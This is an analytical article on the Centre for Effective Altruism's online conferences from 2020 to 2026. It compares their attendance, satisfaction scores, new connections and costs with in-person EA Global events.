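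Admission was much wider than in March. Anyone who had read a few articles or a book about EA could apply, and CEA expected to accept most applicants who were not completely new to the ideas. Applications were open until the day before the conference. Attendees paid what they wanted, with a minimum of $5 and a suggested price of $40, which the organisers estimated would cover their costs if everyone paid it. People could also pay $80 to support another attendee.

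One applicant complained that the registration process had about 40 questions, many asking for detailed information. The applicant wrote that a long form might make sense for a physical conference with few places, but made less sense for an online event. The organisers replied that most of the questions were optional and did not affect admission. CEA was using them to learn about the community, and had already tried to make this clearer after earlier feedback. Half of the attendees got a long application form and a short registration form, and the other half got the reverse.

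The applicant was satisfied with this answer, but CEA shortened the form anyway. In its annual review, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) wrote that the number of questions had frustrated several people and that it had removed some. It also started to accept PayPal, because the conference had accepted only cards, which are less common in some countries.

The mid-year update gives 1,424 attendees from 57 countries, while the annual review gives 1,389 from over 60. The update also gives 1,389 as the number of active Grip users, so the review probably counted only those users. CEA had aimed for 1,000 attendees, 700 one-on-one meetings and a net promoter score above 30. It recorded 2,495 meetings and a net promoter score of 43.

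If each meeting was between two active users, the average user had about 3.6 meetings (2 × 2,495 ÷ 1,389). Grip also recorded 10,456 "connections", or about 15 per user on the same assumption. But attendees reported in the survey an average of 4.9 new people they felt able to contact, so a connection in the app evidently meant much less than one in the survey.

YouTube peaked at 434 simultaneous viewers, a third more than in March, although the number of Grip users had tripled. The talks had not necessarily become less popular, since fewer people watch at the same moment when sessions run around the clock.

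The average likelihood to recommend was 8.44, up from 7.82 in March and close to the usual score for an in-person conference. CEA said that lessons from March had contributed to this. They may well have, but we can't tell which change helped, because the format, hours, price and admission rules all changed at once, and the organisers had months to prepare instead of two weeks.

The audience was different too. Most people with access to Grip in March had just had a trip to San Francisco cancelled. For many June attendees, the conference was their first chance to attend any EA event, and they might also have rated the March conference higher than its own attendees did. More networking doesn't obviously explain the higher score in June, since the average number of new connections rose only from 4.4 to 4.9. CEA had split applicants between two versions of a form, but it did not run a similar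 comparison for the conference.

### The other events of 2020 and 2021

CEA then made its online events more specialised. It held two introductory events with university groups in Europe and the United States. A talk by MacAskill, Gass and Habiba Islam was followed by 44 discussion groups, so that newcomers could meet people from their area straight away. Almost half of survey respondents had never been to an EA event before.

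The EA Student Summit in October 2020 paired students with professionals willing to advise them. CEA aimed for two one-on-one meetings per attendee, and survey respondents reported an average of six meetings and 4.4 new connections, so many of the meetings did not produce a lasting contact. Of the 192 respondents, 102 had made an important connection and 12 had made a major change to their plans. One had believed that working on AI policy required a doctorate in machine learning, and learned that a master's degree was probably enough. But 759 students had registered, so at most about a quarter of them answered the survey, and the less active ones probably did not.

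EAGxAsia-Pacific followed in November. It grew out of in-person conferences that organisers in Singapore and Australia had been planning. CEA scheduled it for the region's time zones, which the March broadcast had not suited.

Attendees of colour scored the March conference lower than white attendees did, but scored both EAGxVirtual and the Student Summit higher. Women and nonbinary attendees scored EAGxVirtual higher than men did, but scored the Student Summit lower.

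In 2020, 4,252 people attended CEA's six online events, compared with about 1,555 at its events in 2019. (Someone who went to two events may be counted twice.) Online attendees made an average of 4.6 new connections each, compared with 8.4 in person the year before. CEA later estimated about 15,500 new connections for 2020 and 8,900 for 2019, but only the 2020 total includes EAGx conferences.

Neither of the in-person conferences that CEA had announced in March 2020 took place on time. After London 2020 did not go ahead, CEA advertised a London conference for April 2021. In *Save the dates* (2021), CEA's events team postponed it again, to 29–31 October 2021, to have a better chance of meeting in person. It took place then, a year later than originally planned. The San Francisco conference promised for 2021 was not among the dates announced that January and apparently never happened. CEA next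 scheduled a San Francisco conference for July 2022.

CEA held EA Global: Reconnect online on 20 and 21 March 2021. According to *Apply now for EA Global*, it had about two hours of talks a day, half as much as the first virtual conference in March 2020, and left the rest of the time for conversation. Applicants had to give an example of how they had applied EA ideas to their career, studies or donations, so the event returned to EA Global's narrower audience. CEA's EA Global account has recordings of the talks by Ord, the journalist Ezra Klein and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell.

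The October 2021 London conference allows a closer comparison of the two formats than any of these events, because about 900 people attended in person and 630 attended online on the same weekend. The online attendees made less than a quarter as many new connections as those who attended in person.

| | Attendees | Likelihood to recommend | New connections per attendee |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global: Virtual, March 2020 | 456 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
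| EAGxVirtual, June 2020 | 1,389 to 1,424 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| Introductory events, 2020 | 867 | 8.4 | – |
| EA Student Summit, October 2020 | 759 students, 193 professionals | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| EAGxAsia-Pacific, November 2020 | 526 | – | – |
| EA Global: London 2021, online | 630 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| EA Global: London 2021, in person | about 900 | 9.1 | 10.2 |

The comparison is unfair to the online format, though, because CEA admitted that it had not put much work into it. A staff member said that people at the venue were too busy to meet online attendees and that the organisers also focused mostly on the venue. CEA responded by holding separate online conferences instead of combining the two formats. One attendee whose travel plans ruled out London still found the online part very valuable.

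### What online events cost

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) says on its conference page, *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, that its events cost $500 to $2,000 per person, with EAGx conferences at the lower end and EA Global at the higher end. It attributes the cost to a shortage of large, well-located venues, which charge heavily for catering and audio-visual equipment. EA Global cost more in 2022 and 2023, at roughly $1,500 to $2,500 per person, according to CEA's *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team activities*.

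These figures aren't directly comparable with the $40 for EAGxVirtual. The $40 was a suggested price, based on a forecast made before anyone knew how many people would come or what they would pay, and the forecast may have left out staff and volunteer time. The in-person figures are CEA's own account of its spending in later years, when prices were higher. The right comparison for the $40 is the default EA Global ticket, which costs $500 and often doesn't cover the cost of a place.

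CEA spent $560,000 on its whole events programme in 2020, according to its annual review, or about $130 for each of the 4,252 online attendees. This total probably includes staff pay, and it also covers a retreat and a small meeting of EA leaders, so the conferences themselves must have cost less. At 4.6 connections per person, each connection cost about $28. If an in-person conference cost $1,500 per person and each person made ten connections, each connection would cost $150.

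A CEA staff member partly accepted this reasoning in the discussion of *How much do EAGs cost and why*, a Forum post from August 2023. They wrote that virtual conferences seemed to produce about half as many connections per person but "cost way less", so CEA might hold only virtual events if connections per dollar were all that mattered. But they thought it would be a mistake to use only that measure, because the real aim was to change what people do with their careers, and online events seemed much less likely to persuade someone to, for example, drop out of a PhD.

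The staff member called this an intuition, and CEA had no measure of career changes per dollar to check it against. It is plausible, since deciding to change careers may take several long conversations. But CEA would need to follow up with attendees of both kinds of event to find out whether the difference justifies spending several times as much on each connection.

### From a substitute to an introduction

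EAGxVirtual returned on 21–23 October 2022 and again in November 2023. Attendees often praised how many countries took part. In the *Progress Open Thread* (2022), a speaker pointed out that nobody had needed a visa, and in the *Progress Open Thread* (2023), a workshop host remembered people from India, Indonesia, Ethiopia and at least nine other countries in one session. The 2024 conference drew more than 1,000 people from over 75 countries, according to *Save The Date* (Solar and Sargent, 2025), which is more countries than in June 2020 but possibly fewer people.

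In 2025 CEA replaced EAGxVirtual with EA Connect, a free conference that it ran itself on 5–7 December. Sargent described the format as very similar, with talks, workshops, networking and mentoring. EA Connect also had an online venue, open day and night, for unplanned conversations, which the March 2020 conference had lacked. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Connect 2025* (2025), admission would not depend on previous involvement in EA.

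People recently accepted to an EA Global or EAGx conference could book one-on-ones with one another, while everyone else could book them only with mentors. The Centre for Effective Altruism explained that newcomers at past conferences had gained more from structured mentoring than from finding their own way among peers. In March 2020, people without a place at the San Francisco conference could not use the meeting app at all.

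EA Connect was the largest event CEA had ever run. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) reported in *CEA is growing again* that CEA's virtual events had 2,630 attendees in 2025, up from 1,230 in 2024. EA Connect can't have drawn more than 2,630 people, and must have drawn more than the roughly 1,530 who attended London 2021 in person or online.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) now uses online conferences mainly to reach new people. Its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) calls EA Connect a "virtual outreach event". When CEA measures its growth, it counts people at virtual events as "exploring" EA, and people at EA Global as starting to act on it in substantial ways. EA Global had 2,943 attendees across three in-person conferences in 2025, at its lowest cost per attendee in four years.

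EA Global remained in person in 2026, with conferences in San Francisco in February and London in May. In late October, CEA listed nine upcoming conferences, none of them online. CEA had announced EA Connect 2025 more than three months ahead, so it probably had no plans to repeat it in December 2026.
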